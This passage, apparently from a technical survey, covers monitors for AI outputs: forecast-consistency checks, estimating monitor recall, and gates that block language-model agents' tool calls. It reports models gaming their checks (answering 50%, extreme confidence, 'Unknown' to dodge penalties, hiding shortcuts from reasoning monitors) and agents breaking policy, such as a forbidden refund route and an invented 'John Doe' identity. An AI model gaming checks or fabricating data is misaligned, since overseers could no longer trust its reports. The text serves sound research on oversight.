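The sum falls, and it would fall by the same amount if party B won. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier proof that moving to the nearest consistent forecasts reduces the summed squared error whatever the outcome. The reduction is at least the squared distance that the forecasts move, which here is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

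The guarantee covers the sum of the squared errors, not the error of each forecast. The correction raises the squared error of the forecast for party A from 0.16 to 0.25, so someone who asked only about party A gets a worse answer than the model originally gave.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, show the difficulty with another example. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts can't both be right, because every win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, the correction improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it worse. Nobody can tell from the two forecasts alone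 which of these cases holds.

Paleka and colleagues tried automatic correction with ArbitrageForecaster, a system built on GPT-4o mini. For each question, the system generates a related one, such as its opposite, and forecasts both. It then changes the two forecasts to the consistent values that the imaginary trader would choose, and returns the new forecast for the original question. It can repeat the process on its corrected forecasts, and the researchers tried up to four rounds.

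The system became more consistent on the rules it used for correction, most of all on negation. It did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate in its forecasts. The researchers tested only a few versions because repeated rounds are expensive, so a system that used all ten rules might do better.

Such a system can still violate the consistency rule it uses. Suppose it forecasts 50% for a question, 60% for a paraphrase of it and 70% for a paraphrase of that paraphrase. If asked the original question, the system averages the first two forecasts and returns about 55%. If asked the first paraphrase, it averages the last two and returns about 65%, so the two answers are still ten points apart.

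Fluri and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they changed only the prompt. They told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs, but large paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Large violations of Bayes' rule also rose, from 58.8% to 68.6%, though the researchers don't consider that change significant. Making a model more consistent in one respect doesn't seem to make its picture of the world more consistent overall.

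### Training a model to pass the checks

Training changes the model itself, so it might achieve what correction and prompting did not. But the model may learn to pass the check without becoming more accurate, for example by always answering 50%.

Dragonevskiy trained small language models against a simulated trader, penalising a model whenever the trader could make a guaranteed profit. Guaranteed profits from betting on both a statement and its negation fell about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs produced a model that gave uninformative answers. He then added a term that rewards calibration, meaning that events forecast at 70% should happen about 70% of the time. With this term, the models became more consistent without losing accuracy on their tasks.

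A model can also pass a consistency check by being extremely confident. If it gives every statement a probability of either 0% or 100%, and gives the statement's opposite the other value, it never violates the negation rule. In Dragonevskiy's largest model, with 7 billion parameters, contradictions almost disappeared, but the model was also close to fully confident on most questions. He concludes that part of its apparent consistency came from this overconfidence.

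Similarly, if developers penalise a model for discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning, it may learn to stop mentioning them while still taking them.

One way to avoid such effects is to train on outcomes and use the consistency checks only for testing. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, did this with OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model. They generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. They rewarded the model for right answers and for stating suitable probabilities, but not for consistency.

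On 302 questions about later events, the trained model was more accurate and better calibrated than before. The paper's main text reports that its arbitrage score on the ten rules also improved by 44%, but the results for the individual rules show a smaller average improvement of 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. Violations of the rule for "A and B" fell by 75% and those of the consequence rule by 67%, but violations of the negation rule, the simplest check, rose by 46% even though the model had become a better forecaster.

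When Chandak and colleagues rewarded the model only for giving suitable probabilities, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases, because this avoided a penalty. Adding a reward for right answers reduced these cases to about 4%.

Yuan and colleagues combined training on outcomes with training on consistency. Their method has three steps:

1. For each question, a language model writes related ones, including its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. With the original question, this makes about seven questions on average.
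2. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, forecasts each question separately and explains its reasoning.
3. A smaller model reads all the forecasts and explanations together and produces a new forecast for each question.

The researchers trained the smaller model to reduce the squared error on questions with known outcomes, the contradictions within each group, and the distance from GPT-5.1's original forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 questions newer than its training data. The table compares it with partial versions and simpler methods. All figures are changes from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements.

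| Method | Brier score | Violations: probabilities that should add up to 100% | Violations: order of events that imply one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without the consistency term | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Without GPT-5.1's explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
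| GPT-5.1 told to satisfy the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The full method improved both accuracy and consistency, which ArbitrageForecaster had not done. But the gain in accuracy doesn't seem to come from the pressure to be consistent, because the model was just as accurate without the consistency term. When the explanations were removed instead, the model was nearly as consistent as with the full method but lost most of the gain in accuracy. The explanations probably help because, unlike the numbers, they contain evidence about which of two contradictory forecasts is better founded.

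Averaging ten forecasts of the same question also did fairly well, and its difference in accuracy from the full method could be due to chance. When GPT-5.1 was shown the rules, it followed them perfectly but its forecasts got worse (last row), so showing a model the rules may not be a good way to correct it.

In all these studies, the evidence that forecasts improved is accuracy on separate questions, as it was for the traffic detector that Kang and colleagues retrained on its own alarms. After developers train a model on a check, a low number of violations is much weaker evidence that its answers are good.

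### How consistent current models are

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit.) They showed each model 60 days of returns for a stock and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, from a large fall to a large rise. They then asked for the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges, with each of the 14 questions in a separate session.

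Their method finds the most profitable set of bets against all 14 answers together, rather than testing one rule at a time. The result is the minimum amount by which at least one forecast has to move to make the whole set consistent. The 60/60 election forecast scores 0.1 because at least one of its two numbers has to move by ten percentage points or more.

In one especially inconsistent case, a model gave a 40% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise and an 81.67% chance that one or the other would happen. The first two add up to only 78.33%. Moving each of the three forecasts by 1.1 percentage points would remove the contradiction, so the score was 0.011.

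GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most consistent, with an average of 0.002, or a correction of about 0.2 percentage points. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least consistent, with an average of 0.199, or about 20 percentage points. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more consistent ones were generally more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

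Andrews and Sarkar then examined GPT-OSS-120B more closely. When they asked it the same question five times, all five answers were identical in 95% of cases. A monitor that compared repeated answers would therefore have detected very little, but comparing answers to related questions did reveal contradictions.

The contradictions almost disappeared when the model received all 14 questions in one prompt. A monitor that asks its questions together may therefore miss contradictions that users get when they ask the same questions one at a time. It should ask them separately, as users would.

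Irrelevant remarks in the prompt made the model less consistent. Its inconsistency score rose when the user mentioned having had coffee or a phone battery at 70%. It rose most, up to about tenfold, when the user said they felt optimistic about the stock or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also produced more contradictions than questions about one stock on one day. The low average of 0.002 is close to a best case, since it comes from simple questions in a plain prompt and from a model the researchers chose for closer study because early tests suggested it was unusually consistent.

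These results all concern stock returns, and the models could rank differently in other fields. The researchers also asked most models each question only once, to save money.

### Consistent but mistaken forecasts

A forecaster can pass every check and still be badly wrong. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that forecasts are consistent if they fit some set of beliefs that obeys the laws of probability, but those beliefs could be terrible. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that would pass all 14 questions despite being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

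Asking more questions can sometimes expose such a forecaster. In Andrews and Sarkar's method, adding a question to the set may raise the arbitrage score but never lowers it. For example, a model that is consistent about each of two stocks may contradict itself when asked about both together. But extra questions don't help if the model's errors are consistent with each other, as many systematic errors are.

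Forecasts of scientific progress show that wrong answers can be consistent with each other. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that leading models consistently overestimated how long future advances would take. A forecaster that expects every advance three years too late still puts them in the right order and gives each one a higher chance of happening by 2035 than by 2030, so its answers don't violate the consequence rule. The models were also overconfident when they judged whether an advance would happen, with an average gap of 16 to 31 percentage points between their confidence and their accuracy. Overconfidence doesn't violate the negation rule either, since 95% and 5% add up to 100%, as do 70% and 30%.

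A monitor can detect these errors only by using information from outside the model. It can, for example, include questions whose answers are already known. If a model forecasts an advance for 2029 and a laboratory has already published it, the forecast is wrong even if it is consistent with the model's other forecasts. A few such questions can also show whether a model tends to predict advances too late or with too much confidence, and users can then treat its other forecasts with more caution.

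Another option is to compare the forecasts with prices in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses these prices as a baseline in Prophet Arena, a test that covered 1,367 events with known outcomes. The market price is available when the model makes its forecast, so a monitor could raise an alarm if the two are far apart. The alarm wouldn't show which of them is wrong, and sometimes it will be the market. The outcome does show this, but usually too late for anyone who has already acted on the forecast.

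## Estimating how many errors a monitor misses

Measuring a monitor's precision takes little work because someone can inspect its alarms one by one. Kang and colleagues needed only 50 alarms for each of their checks. Recall is much harder to measure because the missed errors are scattered among all the outputs that raised no alarm.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and a monitor flags 100 of them, 90 correctly. It misses another 60 errors, so its recall is 90 of 150, or 60%. Checking 50 of the flagged outputs would turn up about 45 errors, enough for a fair estimate of precision. Checking 50 of the 9,900 unflagged outputs would most likely turn up none. Even checking 300 and finding no errors would show only that no more than about 1% are wrong. That allows for up to 99 missed errors, so recall could be from 48% to 100%.

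### Labelling a sample

A random sample of unflagged outputs requires no assumptions about what the errors look like, but it takes many labels when errors are rare. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, describe a method that needs fewer. They divide the outputs into groups and, within each group, sample an output more often if the model's scores suggest it is wrong. They then weight the errors to correct for the uneven sampling. If an output was five times as likely to be drawn as in a plain random sample, an error in it counts as one-fifth of an error.

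They used the method to estimate a model's overall error rate, but it would work equally well on unflagged outputs alone. On a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way estimated the error rate as well as about 900 random ones. The gains were usually much smaller. They also depend on the scores, because an error the model made confidently is rarely drawn, but when it is, it counts so heavily that the estimate jumps. In a breast cancer test, choosing by score without the groups was slightly worse than choosing at random.

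The labels can also be wrong. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) re-examined summaries that people had already compared with their source texts. The researchers used a language model to suggest further errors, then checked its suggestions. This raised the number of known errors by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131, and showed that 128 of 500 summaries labelled error-free contained errors. With the original labels, a monitor that caught one of these errors would have been marked as raising a false alarm, and any it missed would not have been counted.

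### Planting known errors

Researchers can plant a known number of errors and count how many a monitor catches, as You and colleagues did with fake objects in lidar data. The resulting recall applies only to errors like the planted ones. Dario and colleagues show how much this matters by testing two monitors for the runway detector from the first section on ordinary and deliberately damaged images. One monitor checks whether an image's brightness, saturation and two other properties are unusual, and the other checks the detector's internal values.

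| Images | Model's error rate | Image check: recall | Image check: false-alarm rate | Internal values: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 100% | almost 100% | 12% |

The image check catches every error on noisy images because it rejects practically all of them, including those the model gets right. Someone who tested it only on noisy images would therefore conclude that it misses no errors.

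Guérin and colleagues argue for this reason that a monitor should be judged on whether it catches wrong outputs rather than whether it recognises unfamiliar inputs. Their evidence includes the earlier result that their perfect detector of unfamiliar images still missed many errors. The share of errors such a detector misses also depends on how many of the images are unfamiliar. For example, if a model gets 5% of familiar images and all unfamiliar images wrong, the perfect detector catches 95% of the errors when half of the images are unfamiliar. When only 1% are unfamiliar, as might happen in ordinary use, it catches 17%, because most of the errors are on familiar images.

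Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in 54 tests, and the ranking depended on whether the monitors had to detect wrong outputs or unfamiliar inputs. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which checks whether the model's internal values stay within the ranges seen in training, had the highest recall for wrong outputs but not for unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers removed the training images that the model had misclassified, the monitor's recall rose from 75% to 77% and its precision stayed at 68%.

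*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) suggests that to verify a monitor of correctness, it may be enough to test whether it recognises artificially altered data. Such a test can show that the monitor is working, but it gives little indication of how many of the model's errors the monitor will catch.

### Waiting for outcomes

Some errors become apparent later, for example when a forecast event fails to happen. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend keeping logs of a running system so that its developers can later study the failures that raised no alarm. This takes little effort, but the results may arrive months late and are incomplete, because some errors are never recorded, such as a wrongly refused refund that the customer doesn't dispute.

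When a monitor's alarm stops a robot, it also prevents anyone from finding out whether the robot would have failed. A simulator can avoid this problem. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a simulated robot arm every few steps, then returned to each saved state and tried different responses many times. They examined 66 failures of one robot model. In 14 of them, carrying on from some moment would probably have succeeded at least half the time. Including a scripted recovery movement as a second possible response raised this to 34. In the other 32, even a perfectly timed alarm would not have made success likely with either response.

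### Comparing two monitors

If two monitors check the same outputs, the overlap between the errors they catch gives an estimate of recall without anyone searching the unflagged outputs. The method comes from ecology, where Petersen used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) explains how it applies to any search by two people or programs.

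Suppose monitor A finds 60 real errors, monitor B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. A has found 30 of B's 50 errors, or 60%. If A is equally good at finding the errors that B missed, its 60 errors are 60% of the total:

total = A × B ÷ shared = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The monitors have found 80 different errors between them, so about 20 have escaped both. A's recall is 60% and B's is 50%. People still have to inspect the alarms to confirm which errors are real.

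Webster and Kemp derive a more accurate formula for the number missed:

missed = (A − shared + 1) × (B − shared + 1) ÷ shared = 31 × 21 ÷ 30 = 21.7

Their formula for the standard deviation gives 8.8 here, so the estimate is about 22 missed errors, give or take 9.

The calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to find and that one monitor's success doesn't depend on the other's. If both monitors find the same easy errors, the estimate is too low. With 45 shared errors instead of 30, the estimate falls to 67, which suggests that the two monitors together missed fewer than two errors. Errors that neither monitor can detect, such as pedestrians who never get a box, don't affect the counts. If there are another 100 of these, the original estimate is still 100, but the true total is 200 and A's recall is 30%.

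Webster and Kemp acknowledge this weakness but consider a lower bound better than no estimate. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a related formula, based on how many items a search has found once and how many twice, and also treats the result as a lower bound.

The estimate can also be too high. A flicker check and a check on objects' size detect different kinds of errors, so they may have very few in common. If they had only 10 errors in common, the formula would give 300. The best pair for this purpose detects the same kind of error using different evidence, such as data from a camera and a radar.

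### How overlapping misses limit combined monitors

Overlap also determines how much a second monitor adds. If two monitors each catch 80% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so together they catch 96%. If they miss the same errors, together they still catch only 80%. The table includes a case in between, where no monitor can catch 10% of errors and the other misses are independent.

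| Monitors, each with 80% recall | Independent misses | 10% of errors invisible to all | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 88.9% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.9% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 90.0% | 80% |

In the middle column, two monitors achieve nearly all that any number could.

The three runway monitors from the first section missed errors almost independently of one another, probably because each uses different evidence. On ordinary images, they caught 23%, 20% and 20% of the errors. If their misses had been fully independent, the three together would have caught 51%, compared with the 48% they actually caught.

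Language models that check text are likely to overlap much more. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B to list everything in a summary that the source text did not support. Claude did best, with a recall of 67% and a precision of 66%. The researchers then examined 150 missed errors for each model. For all four, the most common kind was a true fact that was missing from the source. In one example, the source says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu.

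The models seem to have missed these errors because they already treated the added facts as true. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about such facts directly, it gave most of them a high probability of being true. The researchers also replaced the true additions with similar false ones, for instance by naming a different city, and 88.1% of the replacements were caught.

Adding a true fact often does little harm, but a checker that passes true additions because it believes them would probably also pass false ones that it believes. That would produce shared errors like those Gorbett and Jana attribute to shared gaps in knowledge. The study did not test false beliefs directly, and its models date from 2024.

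All these combined figures assume that an alarm from either monitor counts. Two independent monitors with false-alarm rates of 5% then have a combined rate of 9.75%. If the system acts only when both raise an alarm, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.25%, but recall falls from 96% to 64%. Peisakhovsky and colleagues saw a similar loss when they had each model first decide whether a summary contained any error and list individual errors only if it answered yes. Average recall fell from 57% to 42%.

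### When errors are rare

Even a monitor with high recall can be impractical if errors are rare. Suppose 100 outputs in a million are wrong, and a monitor has 99% recall and the 5% false-alarm rate reported for PercepGuard.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output wrong | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Output right | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,094 | 949,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only one alarm in about 500 is real. A person who spent a minute on each would need more than 800 hours to find the 99 errors. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%.

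A comparison of driving monitors shows the same effect where errors are less rare. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia model that plans a car's path and writes a short reason for it. Their monitors check whether the path matches the manoeuvre stated in that reason. In the best version, Claude Opus 5.5 makes this comparison and is also given the path's position relative to the lane. Without this information, following a bend can look like changing lanes. The researchers tested the monitors on 100 plans, 9 of them unsafe.

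| Monitor | Unsafe plans flagged (of 9) | Safe plans flagged (of 91) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude compares reason and path, with lane information | 7 | 18 | 28% |
| Claude compares reason and path, without it | 5 | 28 | 15% |
| Fixed rules compare reason and path | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Another road user is within two seconds' reach | 4 | 33 | 11% |
| Camera image is unusual (better of two versions) | 3 | 16 | 16% |

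Even a monitor that detected everything that people judged to be a mismatch would have had a precision of only 27%, because most mismatched plans were safe. It would also have missed the two unsafe plans that matched their stated reasons.

The best monitor's recall of 78% comes from only nine unsafe plans, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 94%. The same monitor flagged seven of 15 other unsafe plans, which were taken from hazardous or unusual scenes. The main test also excluded 50 plans whose stated reasons were unreliable, for example because they mentioned a car that wasn't there. Those 50 contained 8 of the 17 unsafe plans in the full collection, so the monitor's recall over all unsafe plans is unknown.

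How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each alarm costs and saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated this for a monitor that stops a robot arm and restarts its task when the arm has made no progress for some time. They measured all costs in restarts. Their figures imply the following for 1,000 attempts:

- 137 attempts fail, and the monitor catches 121 of these. Stopping early saves about 0.09 restarts each time, or 11 in total.
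- Each false alarm costs about 1.24 restarts, because the robot has to repeat an attempt that would have succeeded.
- The monitor therefore breaks even at about nine false alarms among the 863 successful attempts, a rate of 1%.

The actual rate was 7.25%, so the robot would have done better without the monitor. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would have saved time only with a false-alarm rate below about 3%. On a weaker robot model that failed 34% of the time, a different monitor saved a little time. These calculations count only lost time, because every failure in the simulation was an attempt that ran out of time. A monitor that prevented injuries or broken equipment could be worth using even with many more false alarms.

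The time limit also made failures misleadingly easy to detect. Every failed attempt lasted exactly 220 steps, so by the end, a score that only counted steps separated failures from successes perfectly. The progress monitor's AUROC was 0.979 over whole attempts but only 0.637 over an early part of each task, when an alarm would have been more useful.

### Thresholds and repeated alarms

Most monitors calculate a score and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. A more sensitive threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct outputs, as with the *TRIM* monitor described earlier. When the monitor is a language model, the wording of its prompt can have a similar effect. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues told GPT-4o that a summary definitely contained errors, its recall rose from 51% to 55% and its precision fell from 77% to 70%.

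A threshold chosen on one set of data may behave differently on another. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set several monitors' thresholds to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. On new data, the rates ranged from 2.3% to 26.5%.

Checking a text repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if a monitor flags a safe text at any step while the model is writing it. If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a safe text of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

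Requiring several alarms in a row reduces this problem. Suppose a monitor checks ten video frames a second, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a recall of 80% per frame, and the results for successive frames are independent. It raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row reduces these to about four, but the monitor then misses every error that lasts only one or two frames. It catches 51% of errors that last exactly three frames (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 96% of those that last ten. In a car, waiting for the two extra frames also uses up some of the braking distance that Cheng and colleagues warn about.

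Successive frames are rarely independent, because whatever causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there in the next. The umbrella that confused the drone monitor, for example, would stay in view for many frames. If every false alarm lasts at least three frames, the rule delays false alarms but doesn't prevent any. Engineers therefore need to measure the false-alarm rate of such a rule on continuous recordings, because multiplying the rates for single frames can greatly underestimate it.

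## Checking the actions of language-model agents

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by searching a database, changing a booking or deleting a file. It acts through tool calls. To cancel a booking, the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, such as the booking number. Ordinary software then carries out the call and returns the result to the model.

People can ignore a bad forecast, but they may be unable to restore a cancelled booking. A monitor for an agent therefore has to work as a gate, a check that a proposed action must pass before the software carries it out. It works in four steps:

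1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. The gate reads the call and the recorded state, which can include earlier calls, their results and the contents of the database.
3. The gate tests the call against its rules.
4. It allows the call, blocks it, or sends it back with a reason so that the agent can propose something else.

Tool calls are easier to check than free text because their names and arguments have a fixed form, so a monitor can compare them with the rules without translating them first. Someone still has to translate the policy into those rules, and may make the errors described earlier.

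### Rules about single actions and rules about order

AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, builds each rule from a trigger, a condition and a response. An airline's ban on cancelling trips that have already begun could take this form:

trigger: the agent proposes to cancel a reservation

condition: the passenger has already flown part of the trip

response: block the call and tell the agent why

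Whether a call is acceptable can also depend on what the agent did before it. A shop's agent may look up an order, but only after it has established who the customer is. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a gate for such rules, called Agent-C. In words, their identity rule is:

for every call that reads an order, there is an earlier call that looked up a customer by email and returned the owner of that order

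In one test, a customer named Sofia Li asks to return a camera, and the agent immediately proposes a call to read her order. Agent-C adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and translates the record into logic. A solver then checks whether any later calls could make the record satisfy the rule. None could, because the agent had to look up the customer before reading her order. Agent-C discards the proposed call, and the model tries again. After the agent looks up Sofia Li by email, the same call to read her order passes.

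Some rules require a later step, such as closing every file the agent opens. A gate can't enforce such a rule by blocking the first call, so Agent-C lets the agent open the file and ends the session with an error if the agent tries to finish without closing it.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which a second language model plays the customer. The benchmark has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. The table shows results for the shop tasks.

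| Model | Gate | Tasks with no violation | Tasks completed with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 38% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard (a language model judges each call) | 77% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | None | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80% |

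The 100% figures follow from the design, since Agent-C refuses every call that would break one of its rules. They don't show that the rules capture the whole policy. The last column is more informative. Agents completed more tasks with Agent-C, many more for the small model and modestly more for the stronger ones, whereas a gate could have prevented violations by stopping the agent from doing its job. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, at 39% compared with 36%.

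The researchers also wrote 17 shop tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in five. In one test, it tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account instead of the original credit card, although its instructions prohibited this. With Agent-C, it carried out none of the 17. Agent-C also increased the average time Qwen3-32B took on an ordinary task from 333 seconds to 480.

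### Checking the plan before the first action

A gate that checks only the next call may stop an agent at a point where it can no longer finish the task. To avoid this, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent first write a plan, in the form of a flowchart whose branches depend on what the agent finds out as it works. A program verifier then checks every path through the flowchart.

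Suppose an agent plans to look up a booking, check whether the customer made it within the last 24 hours, and cancel it if so. The airline also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't used any of the flights. No path in the plan includes this check, so the verifier rejects the plan and the agent has to repair it before making any calls.

The agent may still depart from its plan, so Soteria also has a gate that checks each call. When the gate blocks a call, the agent can use the remaining steps of the plan to find another way to proceed.

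He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks. Of these, 164 came from the airline and shop simulations in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The other 43 came from Toolathlon, a collection of long tasks that involve files, documents and computer commands. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Tasks | Completed, no gate | Completed with no violation, no gate | Completed with no violation, Soteria |
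|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64% | 52% | 88% |
| Shop | 54% | 46% | 90% |
| Toolathlon | 30% | 12% | 19% |

With Soteria, agents using the four models tested broke none of the 24 airline rules, 33 shop rules and 41 Toolathlon rules. The researchers had written these rules with a language model's help and checked them by hand. While auditing the results, they corrected some rules and added missing ones, so the rules may fit these tasks better than they would fit new tasks.

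Checking the plan was not enough to prevent violations. With a checked plan but no gate, GPT-5.4 mini committed 12 violations on the airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. Adding the gate eliminated them all and raised the share of tasks completed without a violation from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini.

Soteria's advantage over simpler gates may also depend on how much planning it can do. The main experiments allowed eight attempts to repair a plan. When only three were allowed, GPT-5.4 mini with Soteria completed an average of 51% of the airline tasks over five runs, compared with 48% with AgentSpec, a difference that could be due to chance. On the customer-service tasks, an agent with Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as one without a gate, because Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer replies. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, using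 Soteria was cheaper than having no gate.

### What happens after a block

A blocked agent needs to find an acceptable way to continue. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied how often agents did so in 2,970 runs of τ-bench tasks with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, prompted to approve or reject each call, rather than a program with exact rules. After a rejection, the agent could revise its proposal. If the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the third went ahead anyway.

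A separate program then searched the records for agents that had acted before checking the customer's identity, made a change without the customer's approval, or used invented data. A successful run counted as safe only if it contained none of these violations. The table compares agents that had no verifier with agents whose verifier had the policy rules in its prompt.

| Model and tasks | All successes, no verifier | Safe successes, no verifier | All successes, verifier | Safe successes, verifier |
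|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0% | 23.3% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

A third version, whose verifier had only general instructions, did about as well. Its rate of safe success, 5.3%, was the highest in the study. The verifiers made the agents use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

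Sah and colleagues conclude that the verifier was good at recognising violations but the agents were bad at recovering from a rejection. In the shop tasks, GPT-OSS-20B's verifier intercepted 94% of the proposals that broke a rule. The share of blocked runs that still succeeded ranged from 21% to almost zero. Recovery sometimes worked, as in an airline task where the agent tried to change a booking without checking the customer's identity. After the verifier rejected the call, the agent apologised, asked for the customer's details and completed the task safely.

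The 94% is hard to reconcile with the table, though, because nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes in the shop still contained a violation, even with the verifier. The most likely explanation is that the verifier missed a kind of violation that the audit program counted. The audit found invented data in 94% of this model's shop runs. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulation accepted this identity, and the benchmark scored the run as a success. A verifier that reads only text has difficulty telling whether the customer gave a name or the agent made it up. Using the same model as both agent and verifier also makes shared errors more likely.

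Recovery rates were low partly because the agents were weak to begin with. They succeeded in 21.3% of runs without any rejection or tool error, 18.7% of runs with only a rejection, and 7.7% of runs with both a rejection and a tool error. Letting the last proposal through after three rejections made almost no difference, since it happened in only 28 runs and counting those runs as failures changed the result of just one.

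### Gates that raised task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, report a much better result with gates made of short programs. They used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where the tools carry out any correctly formed call even if the policy forbids it. Without gates, 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o mini were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error.

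The researchers added four gates that read the proposed call and the database. With the gates, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 105 of 250 runs (42%), up from 74 (30%). In a repeat with new random seeds, its successes rose from 231 to 323 of 750 runs (31% to 43%). The share of tasks it solved in all five attempts also rose, from 8% to 26%. For GPT-5.2, a stronger model, success rose from 61% to 72%, but the researchers did not repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero.

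They then checked whether each blocked call was one that the benchmark's reference solution also avoids.

| Rule | Calls blocked | Blocked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The fare, timing, insurance and flight status allow a cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| The agent has read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| A baggage change follows the allowance | 42 | 2 |
| The number of passengers stays the same | 9 | 9 |

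The cancellation gate produced almost all the improvement. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, which shows that a program with exact rules can still be consistently wrong if those rules are incorrect.

Reddy and colleagues count a run as successful if the database ends up right, so their results are comparable to the columns for all successes in the table from Sah and colleagues, where the verifier made little difference. There are several likely reasons why the programmed gates did better.

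One advantage of the gates is that they read the facts directly. In one airline task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with the gate handled the task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without it did so at most once in 16. The customer's story can mislead a language model, but it doesn't affect a program that looks up the booking date.

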